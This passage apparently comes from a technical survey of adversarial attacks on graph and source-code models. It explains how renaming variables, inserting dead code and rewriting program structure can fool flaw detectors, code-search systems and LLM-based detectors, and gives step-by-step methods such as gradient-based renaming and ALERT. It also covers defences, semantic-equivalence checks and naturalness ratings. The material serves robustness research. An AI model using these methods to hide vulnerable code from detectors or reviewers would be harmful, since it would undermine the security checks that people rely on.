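If the target has 16 listed words and the required similarity is 0.25, a text with 16 listed words can pass the similarity check with up to 12 harmful ones, and a text with 64 can pass with up to 56. A test that checks only the features would therefore allow a much stronger attack, but the attacker would have to fit those 64 words into a short abstract that makes sense.

The language models left out a larger share of the required words as the lists grew longer, and on Cora the attack was strongest with about 50 of the 500 words. The models were GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3. Current models are far more capable and could probably include more of the required words, so the attack may now reduce readability less.

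The attack's effect also depended on how the defender turned text into numbers. When the defender used a language model's numerical summaries of the abstracts instead of word lists, accuracy under the same attack was about 78% rather than 48%.

Lei and colleagues also tested a defense that replaces the GNN with a language model that reads the papers. On PubMed, the model classified 89.8% of papers correctly from their own text alone, which injected neighbours cannot affect. On Cora, it classified only 67.9% correctly this way, but 74.8% when it also read the neighbouring papers, even though some were forged.

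## How attacks on source code work

A random change to a program usually stops it from compiling, so attackers start with semantics-preserving transformations, which are edits meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. They then look for one that causes the model to make a mistake.

### Types of edit

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that tested code models with such rewritings and counted 121 different transformations. The table lists four types, with the share of studies that used each.

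| Type of edit | Example | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | `buf` becomes `title` | 86.5% |
| Adding code that never runs ("dead code") | `if (false) { int x = 0; }` | 64.5% |
| Restructuring loops and conditions | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | 58% |
| Changing comments | deleting or moving a comment | under 10% |

About half of the studies also changed how a program writes its data, for example `2 * 4` instead of `8`.

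Asgari and colleagues suggest that renaming and inserting dead code are common because they give an attacker the most freedom. A loop has only a few equivalent forms, but a variable can have almost any name, and a branch that never runs can hold text copied from a program with a different label. The effect of an edit also depends on how the code is represented in the model's input. Syntax trees usually omit comments, for instance, so changing a comment can affect only a model that takes the source text as input.

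### Choosing a name by gradient

Yefet and colleagues get around the zero gradient of a discrete input by representing the name as a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every name in the vocabulary. The position of the current name holds a 1 and all others hold a 0. The model's output stays the same, but the loss now has a useful gradient, with one value for each possible name. To make the model predict a wrong label y_bad for a program c, the attack runs as follows:

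1. Pick a variable and write its name as a one-hot vector v.
2. Hold the model's weights θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to v, treating y_bad as the correct label.
3. Take a step of size η that lowers this loss: v′ = v − η · ∇J(θ, c, y_bad).
4. Choose the name with the largest value in v′.
5. Rename the variable everywhere in the program and run the model.
6. If the model does not predict y_bad, repeat from step 2 with the new name, up to a set number of rounds.

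Here is step 3 with a vocabulary of four names, invented gradients and η = 1:

| Name | v | Gradient | v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| `items` | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| `ttypes` | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| `count` | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The attack would replace `array` with `ttypes` and run the model to check the result. To cause any error rather than a particular one, an attacker uses the correct label in step 2 and moves in the direction that increases the loss.

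The variable `array` occurs nine times in the real sorting function, so the renaming that changed code2vec's prediction from `sort` to `contains` edited the code in nine places. Renaming the variable to `mstyleids` instead changed the prediction to `get`, and renaming it to `possiblematches` changed the prediction to `indexOf`.

The same method works with dead code. The attacker declares an unused variable with a random name, then searches for a better name. Declaring `int upperhexdigits` in the sorting function made code2vec predict `escape` with 100% probability.

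Yefet and colleagues tested the attack on functions that code2vec had named correctly. They kept the two best names in each of two rounds, so the search tried at most six names. The table shows how often the prediction changed to any other name.

| How the attacker chooses the name | Renaming a variable | Adding an unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 94% | 78% |
| At random, with as many tries | 66% | 45% |

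Random names alone changed two-thirds of the predictions, so much of the 94% reflects how fragile code2vec is. The measure is also strict, because changing `sort` to a near-synonym such as `sortArray` would count as an error.

Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. Across ten randomly chosen target labels, renaming succeeded between 17% and 90% of the time. For four of the ten labels, choosing names with the gradient worked less well than using a simple count to pick the name most closely tied to the target label in the training data, so an attacker who has that data may not need the model's weights.

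Two GNNs were more resistant than code2vec. Their task was to fill a blank in a C# program with the right variable, chosen from at most five candidates. Renaming an unrelated variable caused an error in 42% of cases for one network and 16% for the other, compared with about 4% for random character changes. In one case, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different function made the network choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. Both variables have the same type, so the program would still compile, but with a bug. The difference in resistance may come partly from the task, since code2vec chooses among about 200,000 function names.

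Yefet and colleagues also tried a defense that finds the variable name least related to the other names in the program and hides it from the model if it is too unusual. This cut the success rate of renaming from 94% to 26% and lowered performance on clean code by about 2%. But the attacker in this test did not know about the defense. An attacker who did could have searched for a name that fits in.

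### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to find effective names by trial and error. In the review by Asgari and colleagues, the simplest attacks make random or fixed edits once, without using the result. Stronger attacks use the model's probabilities as feedback.

One approach is to choose new names by sampling. MHM, an attack from 2020, uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random change and then decides whether to keep it. MHM always keeps a new name that makes the correct label less probable, and sometimes keeps one that makes the label more probable so that the search doesn't get stuck where no single renaming helps.

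ALERT, another attack that tries to keep names natural, begins with a greedy search. It replaces each identifier with a meaningless token and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then renames the identifiers, starting with those that caused the largest drops. For a function with five variables and 50 candidate names for each, this takes about 255 runs of the model, five to rank the variables and 250 to try the names. Testing every combination of names would take over 300 million runs.

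If the greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which can find replacement names that fool the model only in combination. Each member of the population is a full list of old names and their replacements. The algorithm keeps the lists that lower the model's confidence the most, combines and varies them, and repeats. Other attacks evolve sequences of transformations instead of names, or balance fooling the model against keeping changes to the code small.

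Attacks that rely on feedback can require a very large number of queries. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted an older query-based attack to a commercial model and needed about 10.8 million queries for 1,000 pieces of code.

### Sequences of edits, for attack and for training

An attacker can also combine different types of edit. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define an attacker who may apply k transformations in a row to a program x with the correct label y. The attacker looks for

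max L(w, q(x), y), over all sequences q of k transformations

where L is the loss and w the model's weights. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

Their approximation separates the choice of transformations from the choice of words. For each sequence of transformations, they produce a sketch, which is a program with holes where the new words will go. Adding dead code to `copy_name`, for example, gives a sketch with the line `if (false) { int ● = 0; }`. They fill the holes using a version of the gradient method by Yefet and colleagues. With eight transformations, a single edit requires at most eight sketches, but five edits in a row would require 32,768, so the researchers tested a random sample of those sequences.

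Their models predict a function's name word by word. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that the model predicted. Code2seq, a successor to code2vec, scored 41.4 on unaltered code. Inserting a print statement lowered its F1 by 10.2 points, and renaming a local variable lowered it by 2.5. Against code2vec, renaming had done more damage than adding an unused variable. This contrast suggests that the most harmful type of edit depends on the model, although the two studies used different measures and Ramakrishnan and colleagues picked the variable to rename at random.

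Defenders can use the same sketches for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked versions of its training programs, paired with the original labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues generated all the one-edit sketches in advance and searched for the most harmful words during training. The table gives F1 scores on Java functions for a simpler model that reads code as a sequence of words.

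| Training | Clean code | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, with one edit | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

Training against one-edit attacks gave considerable protection against five-edit attacks, and the model also improved on clean code. Training with random words in the holes raised the score under a one-edit attack to 30.1, so most of the gain did not depend on gradients.

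code2seq gained less. On the same Java functions, adversarial training raised its score under a one-edit attack from 19.6 to 27.5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues think this is because code2seq reads a program as a sample of paths through its syntax tree, and a single edit can change several paths at once.

### When the model reads a program as a graph

Many flaw detectors take program graphs as input. These graphs include edges for execution order and data flow, so every edit to the source code also changes the graph. Renaming a variable changes the features of some nodes but not the edges. Inserting dead code adds nodes, much like injecting forged papers into a citation network. Restructuring a loop or condition changes the edges.

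The line `if (ready) send(); else wait();` is equivalent to `if (!ready) wait(); else send();`. Rewriting the first as the second adds a node for the negation to the syntax tree and swaps the two branches. In the part of the graph that records the order of execution, the edge for a true condition now leads to `wait` instead of `send`.

An attacker has less freedom with source code than with a citation network, where any two papers can be linked. Every edge in a program graph has to come from code that compiles and behaves like the original, and one small edit to the code may change many edges at once. An algorithm such as Nettack, which scores edges one at a time, would mostly produce graphs that match no valid program.

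*NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses six code rewrites that change the graph and that a programmer might write. It avoids renaming and dead code.

| Rewriting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split an assignment | `v = (a - b) & 1;` | `int t = a - b; v = t & 1;` |
| Expand a shorthand | `k += 3` | `k = k + 3` |
| Exchange loop types | `while (i < 10)` | `for (; i < 10; )` |
| Negate a condition | `if (a) f(); else g();` | `if (!a) g(); else f();` |
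| Split a condition | `if (a && b) f();` | `if (a) if (b) f();` |
| Reorder a condition | `x > 5` | `5 < x` |

The attacker in this study sees only whether a detector labels a function as flawed or safe, with no probabilities to guide a search. The attack therefore generates many variants of a flawed function and tries them all. For each detector, the table shows the share of correctly flagged flaws that the attack could make it miss.

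| Detector | Type of model | One rewriting, in one place | All variants, including combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Graph neural network | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Graph neural network | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | Graph neural network | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | Language model trained partly on syntax trees | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Language model trained on text only | 1.8% | 2.1% |

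Rath and colleagues conclude that models which use the graph are more vulnerable to these rewritings. Their results fit that conclusion, but the comparison is confounded because they tested the three GNNs on functions from two C projects and the two language models on a different collection drawn from 348 projects.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. For UniXcoder, the researchers turned 178 functions into about 28,800 variants, or roughly 160 per function. The 13.5% is the 24 functions for which at least one variant worked. The number of attempts may also explain why applying a rewriting everywhere it fits was often less effective than applying it in one place. If a function has ten suitable places, the attacker can try ten variants that each change one place, but fewer that combine these changes.

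The rewritings raised the average number of edges per node in the graphs by 10.9%, whereas three renaming attacks changed it by at most 0.004%. However, the rewritings also doubled the number of lines of code on average, which a reviewer comparing the two versions would notice.

To check whether the rewritings look natural, Rath and colleagues showed them to ten people with a background in computer science or software engineering. Nine were students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Six were experienced security researchers, and four had worked as professional developers. All ten found the rewritings natural and said they would not be surprised to see such code in a project. Four would not split a condition or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop themselves, but had seen others do so. One would not split assignments or expand shorthand, but thought beginners might.

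The participants saw short before-and-after examples of each rule. They did not see whole attacked functions, which may combine several rewritings, and they were not asked to tell attacked code from ordinary code. The study therefore supports the claim that each rewriting is acceptable style, but it doesn't show that an attack would pass a code review.

Two defenses reduced the share of missed flaws. A majority vote among the three GNNs lowered it to 16.9% but raised 56% more false alarms than ReGVD alone. Training ReGVD on attacked code lowered it from 47.5% to 7.5% in a test on 40 functions, but required 21,000 extra examples, which almost doubled the training set.

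### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models can look for flaws in code without being trained for it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the security of AI for code that includes new experiments, compared six of these models with UniXcoder, a much smaller code model. Wu, Li and colleagues, who wrote the survey, had trained UniXcoder on the same collection of flaws they used for testing. On code without adversarial changes, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, and the large language models scored 0.61 to 0.66.

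Wu and colleagues then applied six types of attack from earlier work, including misleading names. GPT-4o was the most robust, with an average relative change in accuracy of 4.4%, followed by UniXcoder with 6.1%. Accuracy changed the most for Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by about 19%. The language models had performed almost equally well on clean code, so their clean scores did not predict these differences. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and newer versions have replaced all six language models, but the result is a good reason to measure robustness separately from accuracy on clean code.

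Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* that harmless-looking edits could make five of six models miss at least 87% of the flaws they had correctly flagged before, while GPT-5-mini could miss 44%.

Language models did better at translating code between programming languages, though the evidence is mixed. When Wu and colleagues exchanged loops or rearranged conditions in Java and Python programs, the language models generally lost less accuracy than older, smaller models. One exception was Qwen3, which lost 38% of its correct translations from Python to Java, mostly because it often failed to produce functions in the form the test software required.

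In a second translation test, between Java and C#, language models did better than the older models against three types of attack and worse against a fourth. One of the four deletes part of the program. A faithful translation of what remains would differ from the reference translation, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model made a mistake.

In code search, the attacker tries to make an irrelevant program look relevant. A search engine typically uses a model to turn each query and each piece of code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the code by how similar its embedding is to the query's. Wang and colleagues raise this similarity by renaming identifiers, which doesn't change what the code does, so the program remains irrelevant to the query.

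The attack scores each replacement word by the gain in similarity that the gradient predicts, plus a bonus if the word resembles one in the query. In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data" and the function wrote astronomical data to a file. New names such as `load_fast` raised the function's similarity to the query from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the small model used to compute the attack. They also raised it from 0.02 to 0.47 on a model about 60 times larger, which the attack had not used.

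Across 10,000 pairs of queries and Python code, attacks computed on CodeT5+ also raised the similarity on three other models, one of them commercial, about 99% of the time. By contrast, Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence in 2020 that their attacks transferred between models. The bonus for query words probably explains much of the difference, because a word from the query is likely to affect many models, while a name found by gradient alone may exploit a quirk of one. Removing the bonus reduced the average gain on the larger model from 0.39 to 0.23, while removing the gradient reduced it only to 0.35.

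The damage to search results depended on how many attacked programs were present. Wang and colleagues measured it by the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a query scores 100 if the right code comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. When they attacked 10% of the irrelevant code for each query, the average fell from 74–87 to below 10 on all four models. This is near the worst case because dozens of attacked programs may compete for the same query. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 programs, with one attacked program aimed at each query. The average fell from about 80 to 67 on the two larger models, but the right code was in the top five as often as before.

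The attack also worked on general language models that read the code directly. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given a list of candidate functions and had to pick the one that matched a description. Attacking just two of the wrong candidates reduced GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 92–99% to 70–83%, depending on the programming language, and Gemini's from 92–98% to 72–82%. Both models recovered most of their accuracy when the new names ignored conventions such as underscores between words.

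Further training was not a satisfactory defense. Wang and colleagues first trained CodeT5+ only to resist the attack. This worked, but the share of queries with the right code in the top five fell from 88% to 43%. Mixing in ordinary search examples kept the share at 89%, and the original attacked programs gained 0.04 in similarity instead of 0.40. But when they computed a new attack on the retrained model, the gain returned to 0.35.

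## When a changed program still means the same

The success rates of code attacks are meaningful only if the edits leave the correct answer unchanged. This requires testing whether the changed program behaves like the original when it runs and whether a person reading it would think it does the same thing. These tests correspond to the two channels described by Casalnuovo and colleagues, and a program can pass either one while failing the other. Random variable names preserve the behaviour but can confuse a reader, and changing `<` to `<=` may alter the behaviour without a reader noticing.

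### Why no algorithm can always compare two programs

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, call two functions equivalent if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Equivalence is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of programs. A short example shows why:

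```c
int f(void) { return 0; }
int g(void) { p(); return 0; }
```

Suppose `p` prints nothing and changes nothing outside itself. Then `g` returns 0 if `p` finishes and never returns if `p` runs forever, so `f` and `g` are equivalent only if `p` finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

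Dead code raises the same problem, because a line placed after `p()` is dead if `p` never finishes. Yefet and colleagues note that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. A defender can remove an obvious `if (false)` block before the program reaches the model, but can't be sure of finding every disguised version.

Attackers start from the original program and apply a rule to change it. They need that rule to preserve the program's meaning, but they don't need a general method for comparing programs. An analyst who receives two programs without knowing which edits connect them has a harder task.

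### When renaming is safe

A compiler uses variable names to work out which parts of the program refer to the same thing, so changing a name is safe if all those links are preserved. According to *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026), attacks on code typically change only names the programmer chose, and change each one everywhere it occurs.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, a query-based attack that adds further conditions. ALERT renames only local variables defined in the code, and only to valid names that do not already occur there. It also skips any variable that shares its name with a field of a data structure.

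Breaking these conditions can cause errors that a compiler doesn't catch. In `copy_name`, renaming `buf` to `name` would declare `name` twice, and the compiler would reject the program. But if the programmer had declared `buf` inside an inner pair of braces, the compiler would accept the new name. The call would become `strcpy(name, name)`, which copies the array onto itself.

The conditions also depend on the language. A Python program can look up a variable by its name, stored as text, while running, so even a complete renaming can change what the program does.

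### What compiling, testing and proof establish

Attackers often turn `for` loops into `while` loops. In the recipe that Maveli and colleagues describe, the counter starts before the loop, increases at the end of each round, and the body otherwise stays the same. Here is a loop that adds up the non-negative numbers in a list:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
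}
```

Applied literally, the recipe gives:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

`continue` skips the rest of the current iteration. The `for` loop still increments its counter, but in the `while` loop `continue` also skips `i++`, so the program loops forever at the first negative number.

| Check | What success establishes | Result for this loop |
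|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code follows the language's rules | Passes |
| Running tests | The outputs match on the tested inputs | Passes if no test has a negative number |
| Proof | The behaviour matches on every input, under stated assumptions | Impossible, since a negative number is a counterexample |

Programs often have few tests. Maveli and colleagues built their pairs of equivalent and non-equivalent programs from a collection of Python functions that have three tests each, and they acknowledge that no test suite can cover every input.

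For flaw detectors, the tests may omit the inputs that determine whether a function should be labeled flawed. A name of up to 15 characters fits into the buffer in `copy_name`, so tests that use only such names cannot distinguish the flawed function from a repaired one.

Undecidability doesn't prevent people from proving a particular rule correct. The loop rule would first have to exclude loop bodies containing `continue`, or move the counter increment to the right place. A proof would then cover every program that meets the rule's conditions. The software that applies the rule could still contain mistakes. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, lists provably correct transformation software as a pressing need.

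### A manual check of published transformations

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, wanted to improve flaw detectors by combining their predictions on several equivalent versions of a function. They found 28 publications with 94 transformations that were supposed to preserve behaviour. Nineteen of these publications shared their code, and four of the 19 had several transformations for C or C++.

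The researchers applied 39 transformations from those four publications to real C functions and inspected up to 20 results per transformation. They rejected any transformation that they found had changed a function's behaviour, which ruled out 23 of the 39. None of the 16 that passed came from NatGen, the code-rewriting project that Maveli and colleagues also used to build their Python pairs.

Some of the errors arose because the researchers had applied the software to new data. One renaming tool did not account for assembly code inside C functions. Another transformation moved the declaration of `i` into the first of two loops, so the second loop used a variable that was out of scope. Compiling the changed program would reveal that mistake.

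These findings cast doubt on attack success rates measured using unchecked transformations, because some of the recorded successes may involve programs that no longer do the same thing. The figure of 23 out of 39 counts transformations, so it does not show that 59% of successful attacks are invalid. A transformation could also fail the check because of a single bad result. One that goes wrong on a tenth of functions would have an 88% chance of at least one error in 20, while 20 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

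Hort and colleagues also excluded publications that used only one transformation, including those on the renaming attacks MHM and ALERT. They did not check the attacks by Yefet and colleagues or Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which work on other languages. Renaming, which 25 of the 28 publications used, is easier to do correctly than restructuring a loop.

The 16 transformations that passed still changed 49% of the predictions of two flaw detectors, so incorrect transformations are not the only reason predictions change. But the detectors were right only 62% to 65% of the time on the original functions, so some of the changes must have corrected mistakes.

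### Changes that a reader does not see

A changed program can behave identically to the original and still look suspicious to a reader. Yefet and colleagues argue that the usual idea of an imperceptibly small change does not carry over from images because "every change is perceptible in code". They limit their attack to a single renaming or added declaration to keep the changed program similar to the original. Yet in the same section they say that renaming some variables does not affect readability and can go unnoticed.

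The two statements are compatible if "perceptible" means that someone comparing both versions could find the change. A reviewer looking at a new file has no earlier version to compare it with, so they can't tell that a variable named `total` used to be named `count`.

Invisible and lookalike characters are a harder case. Unicode includes zero-width characters and letters from different alphabets that look the same in most fonts. A person comparing the two versions of a program might see no difference, but a model might split them into different tokens. Such a character has no effect on behaviour inside a comment. If the language allows it in an identifier, it creates a different name, so the attacker has to change every occurrence to preserve the program's behaviour.

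The statement by Yefet and colleagues is therefore true of software that compares files character by character, but not always of people. Software can also list every unusual character in a file without needing the original for comparison. Misleading names made of ordinary words are harder to filter out.

### Measuring naturalness

Naturalness is how far code looks like something a programmer would write. One way to measure it is by how well a language model can predict each token from the ones before it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness*, trace this approach to work from 2012, which used the cross-entropy of a line S with N tokens:

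H(S) = −(1/N) · Σ log P(t_i | earlier tokens)

Lower scores mean more predictable code. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of `return buf;` probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1. The line's score is the average negative base-2 logarithm of these probabilities, (2 + 3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 1.7. If an attacker renames `buf` to `xq7`, and the model gives the new name a probability of 1/4,096, the score rises to (2 + 12 + 0) / 3 ≈ 4.7.

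Scoring each line separately can miss problems that involve several lines. In one example, every line is common, but the combined code tries to use an object that does not exist. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore follow the dependencies between lines and score each resulting sequence as a whole.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "naturalness" meant. The researchers used the interviews to write criteria for naturalness, then asked ten developers to judge 1,178 transformations of programs with known bugs. The developers considered about 60% natural and 20% unnatural.

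This affected robustness tests. Only 52.4% of the inputs on which program-repair models proved unreliable came from natural transformations. Le-Cong and colleagues also tried to judge naturalness automatically by measuring how much a transformation changes the cross-entropy. Given one natural and one unnatural transformation, their measure would rank the pair correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

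### How ALERT and CODA choose names

ALERT restricts its search to names that a code model finds plausible. For each variable, it does the following:

1. Split the name into pieces, such as `index`, `2` and `dict` for `index2dict`.
2. Ask a model trained to fill gaps in code which pieces would fit in each place.
3. Combine the suggestions into 60 candidate names for each occurrence of the variable.
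4. Turn the candidates and the original name into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context, and keep the 30 most similar to the original.
5. Merge the lists for all occurrences and remove invalid names.

In one function, the older attack MHM fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT did so by renaming it to `queue`. Even with its restricted choice of names, ALERT succeeded on 54% of the functions that a vulnerability detector based on the code model CodeBERT had classified correctly.

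*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, an attack that takes variable names from existing programs instead. CODA finds the model's second most likely class for the target program and selects 64 training programs from that class with a structure similar to the target's. It rewrites the target's loops, conditions, calculations and constants to resemble those programs, then borrows their variable names. It starts with the names closest in meaning to the originals and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the program.

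For example, a model correctly labelled a sorting function with 96.5% probability, and its second most likely label was "palindrome". CODA changed the `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, using loops and names that appeared in a real palindrome function. The model then predicted "palindrome" with 90.9% probability. Against the same CodeBERT flaw detector, CODA succeeded on 90% of functions.

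CODA's rule makes natural names more likely but sets no minimum level of naturalness, so if the closest names fail, the attack tries less suitable ones. Tian and colleagues also assume that structural rewriting does not affect naturalness, but the developers in the study by Le-Cong and colleagues found unnatural examples of every transformation they judged.

### Why the rating studies disagree

Programmers rated the results of both attacks from 1 to 5. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead used the language model GPT-4 as the main judge.

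| Study | Judges | Pairs of programs | Attacks that seek natural names | Attack that ignores naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 4 programmers | 300 | ALERT: 3.95 | MHM: 1.86 or 2.18 |
| CODA | 4 programmers | 450 | CODA and ALERT: about 4.5 | CARROT: 2.94 |
| Evaluate-and-Purify | GPT-4 | Over 50,000, including other attacks | ALERT: 1.94 | MHM: 1.16 |

Yang and colleagues give both figures for MHM in different parts of their paper. Their raters saw 100 short C programs, each paired with three attacked versions, with the changed names highlighted. The third version came from MHM restricted to ALERT's list of names, and raters judged it only slightly less natural than ALERT's version. The list of names therefore seems to matter more for naturalness than the search method.

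The CODA study used the same design. Its 450 pairs came from 15 models, with ten programs per model and three attacks on each program. In both studies the raters did not know which attack produced which version, and all four preferred the attacks designed to choose natural names. This is good evidence for the ranking, but four people are too few to establish how natural the code would look to programmers in general. ALERT also scored about half a point higher in the second study.

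The raters also gave a single score for the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning", so a low score could mean that the name looked unnatural, didn't preserve the meaning, or both.

GPT-4 gave ALERT a far lower score. Like the programmers, it was given both versions, but its instructions described the changed one as adversarial, which may have lowered its scores. It also rated different programs and considered how well each name fitted its role.

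Mu and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores against those of six human annotators. On ALERT's examples, GPT-4 and the annotators gave the same score 49% of the time and differed by no more than one point 90% of the time. The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 rated most of these examples 1 or 2. A judge who always answered 2 would have been within one point of GPT-4's score 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the task and model.

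However, the close agreement does show that most of the annotators' scores were low too, so the gap between 1.94 and 3.95 is not simply a disagreement between a language model and people. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of programs and the wording of the question, and neither number is a fixed property of the attack.

Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of ALERT's examples are detectable. In practice, a defender usually has only one version of the program, so the researchers trained a smaller model to judge naturalness and tested it on clean code. With a threshold of 2, it wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of programs as attacked. If one program in 1,000 were adversarial and the false alarm rate were 5%, a defender would get about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

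The same model can also replace suspicious names with more suitable ones. This restored 91% to 99% of CodeBERT's correct results, depending on the task. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the defense.

### Natural names that mislead

A name can suit its surroundings and still describe the code wrongly. The similarity scores in ALERT and CODA don't rule this out, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. Consider this code after an attacker has renamed the variable `min`:

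```c
int max = a[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] < max) max = a[i];
```

The code still finds the smallest number in the list. All its names are ordinary, but a reader who trusts the name `max` will think the code finds the largest.

*How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which misleading names hindered readers more than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters of the alphabet, because they led to mistakes. The students tested by Nguyen and colleagues did about equally well with both, so the effect may depend on the task. Still, a strange name gives a reader some reason to check the code, and an attack restricted to natural names removes that warning.

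When the task is to find security flaws, an attack is still valid if the changed code also misleads human readers, because a detector that misses the flaw is wrong even if most people would miss it too. The attack is also still valid if it uses unnatural names, though they make the changed code less likely to pass a code review.

The standard is less clear when the model describes code for people, because names are part of the evidence. Mu and colleagues give the example of a function that turns four bytes into a decimal number. After an attack changed its name from `float4` to `f256`, a model summarised it as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". "Two bits" is wrong whatever the function is called, but "F256" repeats the name the model was given.

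## Human-readable evidence for attacks on graphs

A list of an attack's edits doesn't show which edits changed the prediction or why. Several methods partly answer these questions. Some come from research on attacks or detection, and a domain expert, such as a chemist or a journal editor, could not always name what they report.

### Adding the forged edges one at a time

The vulnerability map that Li and colleagues designed for photographs pastes one attacked patch at a time into the clean image. On a graph, the analyst can instead add one forged edge at a time to the clean graph. Suppose an attack changed the prediction for a target node from the true class y to the wrong class w. The procedure is then:

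1. Run the model on the clean graph and note the probabilities of y and w for the target.
2. Add one forged edge, without the others.
3. Run the model again and record how far y has fallen and how far w has risen.
4. Take the edge out and repeat with the next one.

If the attack removed an edge, the analyst deletes that edge in step 2. The analyst adds an injected node and all its links as a single edit. Any combination of the attack's edits to a citation network produces another possible citation network within the attacker's budget. But applying only some of the edits in an attack on a molecule may produce a chemically impossible structure, for example if they add a bond without removing the one it replaces.

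The averaging model from the discussion of graph attacks shows where this map fails. A target with a score of 0.2 has neighbours at 0.6 and 0.4, so the mean of the three scores is 0.4 and the model assigns class A. An attacker links the target to two nodes that each score −1.0.

| Forged edges in the graph | Calculation | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 3 | 0.4 | A |
| Either one alone | (1.2 − 1.0) / 4 | 0.05 | A |
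| Both | (1.2 − 2.0) / 5 | −0.16 | B |

The map shows a fall of 0.35 for each edge. Neither edge flips the prediction alone, so an analyst who looked only for a change of class would conclude that neither matters. The two falls add up to 0.70, but the whole attack lowered the mean by only 0.56.

The Shapley value removes the discrepancy by averaging over all orders of insertion. Whichever edge is inserted first lowers the mean by 0.35, and the other then lowers it by 0.21. Each edge comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of (0.35 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.28, and the two shares add up to 0.56.

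How much damage each added edge appears to do also depends on which quantity the analyst records. Suppose the model turns a mean m into a probability for class A with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−10m)). The probability is then 98% on the clean graph, 62% with one forged edge and 17% with both. The second edge lowers the probability more than the first (45 points against 36), although it lowered the mean less. The two edges still get equal shares of the total drop, about 41 points each.

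Removing either forged edge from the attacked graph raises the mean to 0.05 and restores class A. The analyst can therefore report that the attack needed both forged citations, which the shares do not show. Anyone with access to the model can check this in a few runs.

### A measured case from Cora

Fang and colleagues published figures for paper 422 in the Cora citation network that show the same effect in a trained GCN. They were testing whether the best long attacks contain the best short ones, but their results happen to include every combination of three forged links.

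| Paper 422 linked to | Fall in the probability of its true class |
|---|---|
| 1669 | 0.325 |
| 2167 | 0.320 |
| 2259 | 0.318 |
| 1669 and 2167 | 0.446 |
| 1669 and 2259 | 0.445 |
| 2167 and 2259 | 0.444 |
| All three | 0.474 |

The three separate falls add up to 0.963, about twice the real total. One likely reason is that the true class had little probability left to lose after the first link. Averaging over the six orders of insertion gives shares of 0.160, 0.158 and 0.156, which add up to 0.474.

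These shares are faithful evidence, but they explain the attack poorly because they show which links the attacker used and not what made the linked papers suitable. The three links are almost interchangeable, and links to papers 2168 and 1281 would have done nearly as much harm (0.314 and 0.306).

The exact calculation takes little compute for small attacks. Five edits have 32 combinations, which require 32 runs of the model. Twenty edits have about a million combinations, so the analyst would have to sample some of the orders in which the edits can be applied instead. After a poisoning attack, the analyst also has to retrain the model for each combination, because most of the damage would not show up in a fixed model. Each retraining should be repeated several times because training involves chance.

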